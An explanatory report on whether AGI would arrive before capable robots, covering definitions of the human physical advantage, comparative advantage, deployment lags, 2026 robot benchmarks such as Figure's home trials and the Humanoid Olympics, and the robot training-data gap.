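# Would AGI arrive before capable robots, and how long would people keep the advantage in physical work?

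## What would it mean for AGI to come before a robotics revolution?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do more or less any work people do, rather than a single job such as translation. The AI systems of the mid-2020s work through a screen, where they write, calculate, program and look things up. But physical tasks take up about 46% of the hours people work in the United States, according to an Anthropic study summarised in El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026). In many forecasts, AI matches people at desk work before robots match them at manual work. If that order holds, there will be a period of years, or perhaps only months, when machines can do the thinking in almost any job but people are still better at some of the lifting, fitting and repairing. How long it would last depends partly on technology and partly on how one defines AGI, a capable robot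 and the end of the human advantage.

### AGI and the robotics revolution

The meaning of "AGI" has drifted since the term left the technical literature, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, and this makes forecasts less useful. Lee (2026) compares several forecasts in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 but does not define it, which makes the prediction hard to score. A Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a median date of 2050, with AGI defined as AI that surpasses a top-10% expert in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Part of the 23-year gap reflects disagreement about AI, but part may come from differing definitions.

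For a comparison with robots, AGI is best defined as AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost. Remote work is anything an employer could give to someone who has a computer and a telephone and never needs to come in, such as bookkeeping, contract drafting or gearbox design. The cost condition matters because an AI that did all of this at five times the price of a person would displace few office workers.

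A system that meets this definition may or may not be able to control a machine. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, thinks it could, because doing every remote job already takes real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and a system with those skills lacks only actuators, the parts that turn a control signal into motion or force. The definition arguably includes the skill, since some surgeons and submersible pilots already work remotely by teleoperation, the control of a robot by a person at a distance. But teleoperators are a tiny share of remote workers, so an AI could fail at their job and still do "essentially all" remote work. Good desk work is also weak evidence of good motor control, because a gearbox drawing can usually take a minute or an hour, while someone catching a slipping glass has to correct their grip at once. Even a system with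 perfect motor control would need a body to do physical work.

In a robotics revolution, robots would become able to do most manual jobs, and manufacturers would build enough of them to do those jobs. The robots need not look like people. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) uses "robot" for any autonomous physical machine that senses and acts, including driverless taxis and mechanical arms. Ability and numbers both matter, because a single laboratory machine that could do every manual job would change little outside the laboratory, and a hundred million robot vacuum cleaners would leave most manual jobs as they are.

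### When does the human advantage end?

There are at least three reasonable tests for when people lose their advantage in physical work, and they give different dates. Under a capability test, people lose their advantage in a task when some robot can do it as well as they can, at any price. Under a cost test, they lose it when a robot does the task more cheaply. Under a majority test, which applies to a trade or a whole economy, they lose it when robots supply most of the physical labour.

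Robots can already do far more physical work than they can do at a competitive price. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for just 0.3% of job tasks. Manual packing is one of the exceptions, with a robot costing $45,400 a year and a person $49,000. El Español reports that robots cost between 3.8 and almost 6 times as much as human welders, cleaners and dishwashers. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, the competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10%. That projection is based on price trends without AGI, so it is a poor guide to what would happen after AGI, but it does show that a robot's ability to do a job implies little about who gets hired. The three-quarters estimate is also less reliable than it looks. Claude did part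 of the rating, according to Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter*, and robots can do about half of all physical tasks only where someone has built the workplace around the machine.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI arrives in year 0, when wheeled robots already carry cable drums around large building sites. In year 1, a robot fits sockets into wall panels in a house factory, where every panel arrives in the same position. In year 3, a robot pulls cable through the open walls of a new building. The hardest part of an electrician's job is tracing an intermittent fault in an old house, lifting the right floorboard and working by touch behind a joist. A robot first manages this in year 6, and so passes the capability test for the whole job. At that point the robot costs $300 an hour and the electrician $60. The robot's price drops below $60 in year 9. Robots don't do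 most electrical work until year 14, because contractors still have vans, staff and habits, and inspectors have to approve the work. People who agree on all these facts could still say that robots overtook electricians in year 1, 6, 9 or 14, depending on whether they count the first task, the whole job, the lower price or the majority of the work.

The early years of that timeline resemble the present. General repair work is similar to an electrician's work, and Anthropic finds that robots can do little of it even in highly controlled environments. According to the same study, robots have become able to do about 2% of the remaining physical work each year. At that rate, they would take about 34 years to become able to do half of the physical work they can't do today. For the gap between AGI and capable robots to be short, AGI would have to make this progress much faster.

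The dates may also come in a different order than they do for the electrician. Driving, packing and carrying take up far more working hours than finding faults in old houses, so robots could supply most of an economy's physical labour while people remained better at some awkward tasks. The date when robots become cheaper than people also depends on wages. An electrician who accepts $40 an hour stays cheaper than the robot for longer, even though the robot's abilities are the same. Some tasks may disappear before any robot masters them. Binder points out that production takes dexterity today because people designed every process around workers with hands. A house that arrives from the factory with its wiring in place needs less of the electrician's skill.

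The period of human physical advantage is the time after AGI in which people still do some economically important physical tasks better than any available machine. The word "available" distinguishes this definition from the capability test. If a robot that can repair wiring exists only as a laboratory prototype, an electrician is still the best option for a householder whose lights have failed.

### Better at everything, and still worth hiring

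"Advantage" has two meanings in economics, and arguments about robots often switch between them. A worker has an absolute advantage in a task when they do it better, or with fewer resources, than the alternative. A worker has a comparative advantage when they give up less of other output to do the task than the alternative would, which is possible even for someone who is worse at everything.

Suppose a machine can spend its computing time either drawing wiring plans or steering a robot arm that fits sockets. The machine and a person produce the following in an hour.

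| | Wiring plans | Sockets |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 12 | 6 |
| Person | 1 | 3 |

The machine has the absolute advantage in both tasks, but the person has the comparative advantage in fitting sockets. In the time the machine takes to fit one socket, it could draw two plans, while the person could draw only a third of a plan in the time they take to fit one. If a builder needs six sockets, the machine can fit them in one hour and forgo 12 plans, or the person can fit them in two hours and forgo 2. The builder therefore gets ten more plans if the person fits the sockets.

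Comparative advantage is a reason to expect people to keep some physical work after robots surpass them, but it doesn't guarantee good pay. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect that as robots improve, people will keep only the tasks in which their comparative advantage is strong, until robots are better than the best manual workers at everything. If a person needs an hour for work on sockets that a machine could do in half an hour, and a machine-hour costs $100, the person can earn up to $50 an hour. If machines become plentiful and the price drops to $2, the most the person can earn is $1 an hour. People could therefore be fully employed in manual trades even after losing their physical advantage over machines.

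### Capability, production and adoption

The time between AGI and the routine use of robots for a task consists of three lags. The capability lag is the time from AGI until some robot can do the task as well as a person. The production lag is the time needed to build enough of those robots. The adoption lag is the time needed to certify, install, maintain and trust robots that already work.

Adding the capability, production and adoption lags together overstates the gap between AGI and a robotics revolution, because the lags overlap. If they last 2, 4 and 3 years, they add up to 9. But if manufacturers start work on factories a year before the design is final, production runs from year 1 to year 5. If regulators and the first customers start work on the early units in year 3, while output is still rising, they finish in year 6, so the gap is 6 years. If all three lags began on the day AGI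 arrived, the gap would be 4 years, the length of the longest lag.

Some of this work can also start before AGI. Where a robot already does a task as well as a person, no capability lag remains, and for manual packing the robot is already cheaper too. But if even one sufficiently important task had a capability lag of 15 years, the period of human physical advantage would last that long, however fast factories built robots for everything else.

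Writers who expect AGI to transform industry tend to treat robot production as the slow part. Forethought observes that developers can run millions of copies of a powerful AI once they have trained it, whereas building a million humanoid robots would take years even with a perfect design. Binder grants that adoption takes time but calls a few years of it "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. That is fair if the question is when the economy will change. But the gap between AGI and capable robots is measured from AGI's arrival, whenever that is, so those few years could be a large part of it.

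### Where the question comes from

In a 2023 interview published by Patel as *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that software would advance faster than hardware. A better program can run immediately on every chip already installed, while a better chip design takes months to reach production and does nothing for existing chips. Physical labour then becomes scarce. People with a smartphone and a headset follow an AI's spoken instructions (AI-directed human labour), and car plants convert to making robots, at up to a billion a year by his estimate. Shulman expected this first phase to last less than a year before robots' combined physical output exceeded that of humans, after which human labour would lose its value "as hands and legs".

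In 2025, Davidson and Hadshar divided the sequence into three stages: AI-directed human labour, then fully autonomous robot factories, then nanotechnology (machines that build at a very small scale). They estimated that the first doublings of the robot stock would take roughly a year each, but they called the piece a rough research note and said they had limited confidence in its conclusions. In an August 2026 essay, Binder assumes no new technology and works from US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. He projects that robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years of AGI.

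All three accounts put the gap at years rather than decades, but they are not independent. An earlier model of Davidson's grew out of work by Shulman, who also advised on it, and Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting one of their two methods for estimating how fast robots would multiply. The literature is small. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why the industrial side gets about 1% of the attention that goes to runaway progress in software. The accounts also share a premise about how well AI can control robots. Shulman assumes superb control software by the time robot production takes off, Davidson and Hadshar start their doubling estimates when AI can move robots as well as people move their own bodies, and Binder argues for something similar in a few paragraphs. Their numbers are best read as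 estimates of the production lag, so someone who expects a long capability lag can accept most of their arithmetic and still expect a long gap.

### How far off AGI is at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, AI falls short of AGI, but how far short depends heavily on the measure. The best model now completes 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index's 240 paid jobs from the freelance platform Upwork to a professional standard, up from 15.8% in July and 2.5% in October 2025, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The test leaves out conversations with clients and projects that run for months. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the regular tasks of the research institute Epoch AI, and the leading models scored 65% on average. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is much less optimistic. It uses the companies'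 internal data to argue that, on real tasks, AI reaches 80% success only on work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, even after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward. The rate of progress is less uncertain than the current level of ability. Anthropic's models have improved at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, according to the evaluation group METR, as reported in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, though people still direct the research and use AI mostly as an assistant. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

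## Which physical tasks can robots do in 2026, and where are people still better?

Robots in 2026 are reliable in workplaces arranged around them and in settings such as open water, where an error of a few centimetres does no harm. People are still better at most work that needs hands, especially in places the robot has never been. The broadest evidence comes from *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), which assessed 14 tasks for Epoch AI: five industrial, six household and three in navigation.

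### Epoch AI's assessment

Rivière and Denain chose tasks that matter economically, use skills needed in other jobs, and had been demonstrated or deployed enough to judge. For each task, they assessed the best robot of any shape on its success rate, its speed compared with a person, its cost, and its ability to handle new objects and places. They left out machines that follow a script or are controlled by a human operator. That excludes most industrial robots in use, such as an arm that welds the same joint on thousands of car frames. They then gave each task one of five grades.

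| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and safely enough for the trade | Picking warehouse items of varying fragility; underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work, but in few places or a narrow role | Delivering food; transporting a person through a large building |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the required skills work fairly reliably in controlled surroundings | Sorting parcels; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
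| Significant limits in the lab | Separate skills work under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Robots have managed only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Two warehouse machines illustrate the top grade. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, stows books and bags of sweets at close to human speed and calls a person in the rare cases when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, though a worker has to move the robot to the right spot. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%. But each machine does only one simple job in a place that hardly changes.

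Robots quickly get worse at connecting cables when the surroundings are awkward. One research robot inserted four types of rigid connector without failing, taking 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, which is harder because flexible cables twist and sag. In both cases the robot had easy access to the socket. Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted to connect the cables inside a desktop computer, which requires routing them through narrow gaps that are hard to see into.

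Robots are even further from assembling furniture. In the closest demonstration, a robot at Berkeley positions one type of wooden plank while a person drives all the screws. In the kitchen, robot arms can grill meat, but people peel and cut the accompaniments beforehand. Figure's humanoid can load plates and bowls into a dishwasher, but not forks and knives.

Most of these robots are also slow, typically taking 3 to 10 times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain think this matters less than it seems, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. But even at 20 hours a day, a robot can replace someone on an eight-hour shift only if it takes no more than two and a half times as long. One that takes four times as long does only five hours of human work. Slowness matters less in a home, where nobody is waiting for the laundry.

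Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, a robot's ability to use a skill on new objects or in new places without extensive retraining. Most demonstrations they reviewed showed a robot doing a task its makers had trained it to do, in the same setting as the training. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, showed a robot unlocking a door and a lockbox, but it oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks rather than locks in general.

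### How a robot foundation model works

Most companies now try to solve the transfer problem with a robot foundation model, a large neural network trained on images, language and robot motion that controls robots across many tasks. The most common kind is a vision-language-action model, which Anthropic describes as mapping camera images and an instruction directly to robot-arm motions. Given an instruction such as "put the plate in the dishwasher" and the current images, the network produces a short sequence of motor commands. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, and then the network produces another from new images, so the robot can correct itself if the plate slips. The network produces several commands at once because a large model is too slow to compute each small movement separately.

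Many systems also divide the work between a slow model that interprets the task and a fast one that moves the body. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a three-layer system from Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids. The top layer interprets the scene and the instruction and sets a goal, such as carrying the bowls to the counter. The second layer is a network that reads the cameras, touch sensors and joint positions and sets a target for every joint 200 times a second. The third, a much smaller network, turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot balanced. Figure trained the third layer in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement.

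Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, combines a four-billion-parameter language model with an 860-million-parameter "action expert" that generates the motions, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. A separate high-level model breaks a request into steps such as "open the drawer". Another model can then draw a picture of how the scene should look when the step is complete, and the action expert works towards that picture. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) explains that the company also labels its training examples by speed and quality. These labels let the model learn from clumsy attempts what poor work looks like, and operators then ask it for fast, good work.

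Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 also builds on a model that had already learned from images and text. According to Rivière and Denain, robots running Gemini Robotics 1.5 have plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer and carried on with tasks despite physical disturbances. There is good evidence that broad training of this kind helps. The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with models trained on a single task in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, and the broadly trained model did at least as well on nearly every task.

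Having a language model supervise a robot doesn't always improve its performance. When Anthropic's Frontier Red Team put language models in charge of a robot model (a vision-language-action model), the combination did worse than the robot model alone, although the drop was small with the best supervisors. The strongest language models did help on tasks that the robot model couldn't do by itself.

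### Unfamiliar homes

The largest published test of whether a humanoid robot's skills transfer to new places came from Figure in September 2026. Its Helix 2.5 model controlled robots in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where the company had collected no data. The robots' chores were putting 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, folding towels and making a bed. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), the robot had to finish the whole chore, with a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel, and Figure counted any human intervention for safety as a failure.

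The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Figure also tested an otherwise identical model that had the same data on the three chores but had not first trained on Index, the company's collection of videos of people doing everyday things. That model succeeded about 9% of the time. The comparison shows that robots can learn something from videos of people that carries over to unfamiliar houses.

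The homes and objects were new to the robots, but Figure had already trained Helix 2.5 on all three chores elsewhere, so the test provides little evidence of how it would handle a chore it had never practised. A 56% success rate is also far below what a household would want. If each chore had that success rate and failures were independent, a robot would complete all three about 18% of the time. It was also slow with towels, taking more than five minutes to fold four in a video described by 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these are the company's own figures, without independent peer review.

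π0.7 offers some evidence on unfamiliar tasks. Physical Intelligence asked it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. Given a single command, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. In an early version of the experiment it succeeded 5% of the time, and then 95% after about half an hour spent rewording the instructions, according to a researcher quoted by BusinessGhana. That is a striking improvement, but it came from a person working out how to explain the job.

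The same model folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had no laundry data from those arms. It succeeded as often as experienced teleoperators who were using the arms for the first time. The operators would presumably have improved with practice, but the result is still good evidence that a skill learned on one robot body can work on another.

Results like these need not conflict with the 88% failure rate on household tasks that *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites from Stanford's AI Index. Robots could fail most household tasks and still do far better on the few that their makers have trained them for.

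### The Humanoid Olympic Games

In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 chores in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that he thought would push robotics beyond its abilities at the time. Robots then mostly learned by imitating hundreds of teleoperated demonstrations. They had almost no sense of touch and, by his estimate, a precision of 1 to 3 centimetres. The five events covered doors, laundry, simple tools, fingertip work and wet work, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. The easier tasks included wiping a counter and folding an inside-out T-shirt. The gold tasks were peeling an orange by hand, washing a greasy pan, using a key, hanging up a dress shirt, and pulling open a self-closing door and walking through it. Robots had to work autonomously and be filmed in uncut video at normal speed, but they could take up to ten times as long as Holson did.

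Holson expected the hardest tasks to remain unsolved for a year or more. By October, IHMC Robotics had won the first medal with a robot that went through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds, and Sunday Robotics later won the bronze for rolling socks. In December, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported completing the gold-medal tasks in three events and the silver-medal tasks in the other two. The company had adapted its existing model to each task, mostly with less than nine hours of new data. A version that started from an ordinary vision-language model, without the earlier training on robots, failed every task.

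Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits Physical Intelligence with completing 11 of the 15 tasks. That count appears to include peeling an orange, which the robot did with a tool, against the rules, and which the company didn't claim as a success. In the key task, the robot picked its key up from a table, although Holson had wanted it to receive the keys in its gripper and line up the right one without putting them down. The robot couldn't do the dress shirt task because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a sleeve.

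The medals show that a robot can do a task at least once, because the contest rewards the first success on video. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, on tasks they had trained for. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might be enough to make them fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. Even so, he cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He was most surprised that robots could spread peanut butter using only cameras, judging force from how the bread and the knife moved.

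Holson's second set of tasks, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, adds difficulties that the first mostly avoided. Several tasks need speed, such as catching a thrown egg, driving a nail with a hammer and throwing a yo-yo. Allowing a robot ten times as long doesn't help it catch an egg. Other tasks need finer finger control, such as opening a granola bar, turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it, or sorting a hand of cards without showing them. Some use the whole body, such as carrying a coffee table through a door with a person, taking the trash down steps to the kerb, or getting into a car and buckling up. In the bedroom event, the gold task is putting a duvet into its cover, for which Holson allows 46 minutes. The bronze task is making a bed with sheets, which is more than Figure's test of Helix 2.5 required, since that test covered only pillows and a duvet.

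Athletic performance is a poor guide to which physical tasks robots can do. OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58. Several of the runners, including the winner, then crashed into a padded barrier. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026) reports that humanoids at the same event struggled to hammer nails. SBS quotes a figure from Huawei, a technology partner of the games, that only a little over 40% of the events required full autonomy. In the other events, human operators may have supplied some of the skill.

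### Paid work and remote help

Most robots in commercial use in 2026 don't look like people. Besides warehouse machines, Rivière and Denain describe thousands of autonomous haulage trucks in remote mines and underwater vehicles that inspect cables and pipes without divers. DYNA Robotics has the best record with soft materials. Its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. But the robots work on simple, uniform items, and in an earlier test with napkins they ran at about 60% of human speed.

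Humanoids have a much more limited track record. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments quadrupled in 2026, but most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms. The best-documented job is at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where Figure's second-generation robot spent ten months in 2025 placing sheet-metal parts for welding. The robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds, according to BMW figures cited in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. BMW had to put up extra safety barriers and partitions. The investment research firm Sacra says the pilot exposed reliability problems in the robot's forearm and wrist electronics, which Figure redesigned for its next model.

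New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* reports that Agility Robotics has a paying customer, the logistics company GXO, and that its Digit robots have moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) there. Tesla began producing its Optimus humanoid in 2026 but is keeping this year's robots for its own tests and data collection. Elon Musk has called reliability a central obstacle, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*. The same article puts the starting price of a Unitree G1 at about $16,000 and says that the Chinese company has shipped thousands of robots, some of them to factories. Neither the price nor the number shipped shows how much useful work the robots do.

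In homes, it can be unclear how much a robot does on its own and how much a remote operator does. The company 1X sells its NEO humanoid for $20,000 with what it calls basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise harder tasks. Rivière and Denain judged that NEO did not appear to be autonomous in an earlier video of it watering plants. Figure faced similar suspicions in May 2026, when it livestreamed a robot at work for more than 16 hours. El Español's *Ya ha empezado* (2026) reports that viewers noticed a gesture that looked like someone lifting a virtual-reality headset. Figure's chief executive insisted that the robots were fully autonomous. The gesture doesn't prove that a person was controlling the robot, because a robot trained on teleoperated demonstrations could copy an operator's habits.

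Companies rarely publish the number of hours between failures, which is what an employer would most want to know. The closest figure comes from DYNA, whose robot folded more than 850 napkins in a 24-hour run without human help, with a 99.4% success rate, or roughly one bad fold every five hours. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports Physical Intelligence's claim that its model ran a laundry robot autonomously 92% of the time at a cleaning business. In an eight-hour shift, that would leave about 38 minutes when the robot was not working on its own. This may be good enough for a laundry, since one person could in principle look after several such robots.

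The table compares the best robots with a competent person on speed and quality, and ignores price.

| Type of task | Best evidence on robots | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinting on a track | 8.64 seconds for 100 metres (OPB) | Robots |
| Unloading heavy boxes from containers | Apparently faster than people, once in position (Rivière and Denain) | Robots |
| Inspecting pipes and cables underwater | In commercial use, without divers (Rivière and Denain) | Robots |
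| Picking varied items in a purpose-built warehouse | Near human speed, over 99% reliable (Rivière and Denain) | About level |
| Plugging in connectors on a production line | Human speed, 99% reliable, on CATL's own claim (Rivière and Denain) | Perhaps level |
| Folding towels and napkins commercially | 99% acceptable on towels, about 60% of human speed on napkins (Rivière and Denain) | People on speed, level on quality |
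| Sorting mixed parcels | About 95% accurate, four times slower (Rivière and Denain) | People |
| Using keys and inserting small objects | Usually 3 to 5 times slower, often unreliable (Rivière and Denain) | People |
| Tidying, folding towels and making beds in unfamiliar homes | 56% of attempts completed (Леви) | People, by a wide margin |
| Hammering nails | Humanoids struggled in August 2026 (Nature) | People, by a wide margin |
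| Assembling furniture, cooking a whole meal | Fragments only (Rivière and Denain) | People, by a wide margin |

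## Why has physical skill been harder to automate than desk work?

Roboticists learned in the 1970s that it was easier to program a computer to reason than to pick up objects, and they still disagree about why. The answer affects how long a gap between AGI and capable robots would last, because AGI would remove only some causes of the difficulty.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or pass intelligence tests at an adult level, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes the shock in the early 1970s when groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their reasoning programs, which then took hours to find and pick up a few blocks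 and often failed. By 1991, computers from Moravec's university could play chess at grandmaster level, but roboticists could build only a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for those tasks. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and he thought people were not very good at it. He thought they overrate it compared with skills like picking up a block, because everyone can pick up a block and nothing reasoned better than people until computers arrived.

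If Moravec is right, machines should master the newest human skills first and the oldest last. He expected general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010 that, with the right software, could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals, and he expected robots with most human abilities by the 2030s.

Ege Erdil argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), an essay for Epoch AI, that natural selection refines a skill only if it is both old and valuable for reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Age alone can't explain why a skill is hard to automate, Erdil argues, because basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Communication had little reproductive value until human culture took off, because an animal that communicates well gains little when the others do it badly.

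Erdil also has a different view of what evolution produced. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and storing a value for each would take about 100 terabytes. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so it can't specify the individual connections. Evolution must have improved the brain's structure and its way of learning, and each person then learns the rest from experience.

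An AI system that learns less well than a person can compensate by training on more data than anyone sees in a lifetime. Erdil therefore expects machines to master a task early if natural selection has done little to refine human ability at it and plenty of data exists. His rough test is how far the best people outperform the median person after the same training, a gap that is large in mathematics research and small in everyday movement. He expected AI to take over software engineering, the abstract parts of research, digital art and parts of senior management relatively early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons later. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but he didn't think their jobs required much dexterity.

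### How the predictions have held up

Both accounts are broadly right that desk work would be automated before physical work. AI now completes 41.3% of the freelance jobs in the Remote Labor Index, while robots can do only some of the steps in cooking a simple meal. But this is weak evidence for Erdil's version, because he wrote it in December 2024, when chatbots were already fluent and most people would have guessed the same order.

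Erdil's emphasis on data fits the evidence better than Moravec's emphasis on how long ago a skill evolved. Moravec grouped common sense with perception, saying the computers of 1991 were a million times less capable than people at both. Language models have since learned much common sense from text, well before robots could use a key reliably. Sight is far older than speech, but programs matched people at outlining objects in photographs in the 2010s, once researchers had fast graphics chips and large collections of labelled pictures.

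Running fits even less well with the idea that skills are harder to automate the longer ago they evolved. Animals ran long before any primate used a tool, yet a robot has now beaten Usain Bolt's time over 100 metres while humanoids struggle to hammer nails. This is probably because robots can learn to run in simulation, but simulation is still unreliable for handling objects.

The paradox is also not a general law. Some tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright a picture is, and others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. People who cite the paradox usually leave out such tasks.

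Something besides computing power must have held robots back, because Moravec's dates for robots were decades too early even though computing power grew roughly as he expected. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the hardware to do so in the 2020s. Erdil estimates that a single AI chip, though not a cheap one, already has about the brain's raw processing power.

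### The 100,000-year data gap

The leading possible explanation is a shortage of data. As Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot*, a robot model learns from recordings of a teleoperator steering a robot through a task, which include camera images and the robot's joint positions. The model predicts each movement, and training reduces the difference between its prediction and what the operator did. Language models could learn from text that people had already written for other reasons, but no comparable public stock of robot recordings exists.

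Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the shortage of robot training data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025). By his estimate, a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings, which many robots had collected in under a year. Collecting a robot dataset of the same size as the vision-language one at that rate would take about 100,000 years.

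Goldberg credits the conversion to a social media post by a researcher at Physical Intelligence and doesn't show the arithmetic, but a similar figure is easy to work out. Potter says the largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, about 114,000 years to read.

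The comparison assumes that an hour of movement teaches a robot as much as an hour of reading teaches a language model. Goldberg thinks robots will need more data because their task is more complex (The Robot Report, *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, 2025). But many robot models start from a language model, so they don't have to learn from scratch what a drawer is. People also learn manual trades in far less time, and many are competent electricians by age 30. The 100,000 years measures how much data current language models use, and manual skill may require much less.

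The one-year figure was soon out of date. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025 by the robotics start-up Generalist, describes 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years. By April 2026, Generalist had over 500,000 hours. NVIDIA has a million hours, or 114 years, and has released a tenth of them, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026). But NVIDIA's recordings, like the ones Generalist uses to train its base model, show people at work and contain no robot motor commands.

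A large fleet of robots could close the gap much faster. If 16,000 robots recorded day and night, they would produce 100,000 robot-years of data in 6.25 years. A million robots would need about five weeks. On eight-hour shifts, those times would triple to about 19 years for the smaller fleet and 16 weeks for the larger one.

However, robots already operate for a great many hours. Five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, according to Market Business News, and if they ran continuously they would complete 100,000 robot-years in about a week. Goldberg points out that companies save little of the data these robots produce, and that most of the robots do extremely repetitive work, such as welding car bodies. More recordings of the same weld would teach a robot almost nothing about folding shirts. Data from more varied work also gives limited help. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg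 co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sorted over 100 million packages, but the skill this data made possible was stacking packages.

Experiments support the view that the variety of training data matters more than the number of hours. *Teach and Grow* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that new objects and surroundings often improve a robot more than further demonstrations under the same conditions. *Mind to Hand* (2025) successfully predicted a robot model's error with a formula in which data loses value each time the model trains on it again.

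Varied data is scarce because a fleet of robots can collect it only by working in many different places, and few customers will want a robot that can't yet do anything useful there. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for one job, then using data from that job to teach them similar ones. He has a commercial interest in this approach, which Ambi follows, but Waymo's robotaxis have improved in the same way. Developers can instead pay teleoperators to produce data, but then every hour of data takes a robot and an hour of someone's work. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful, partly because operators often can't feel what the robot is touching.

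### Does more data reliably make robots better?

In 2025 there was good reason to doubt that the language-model approach would carry over to robots. *Sim-to-Real Dynamic Object Manipulation on Conveyor Systems via Optimization Path Shaping* (2025) raised this doubt and argued that robots still coped poorly with unseen environments despite heavy investment in large datasets. Several groups have nevertheless found steady improvement over the ranges they could test.

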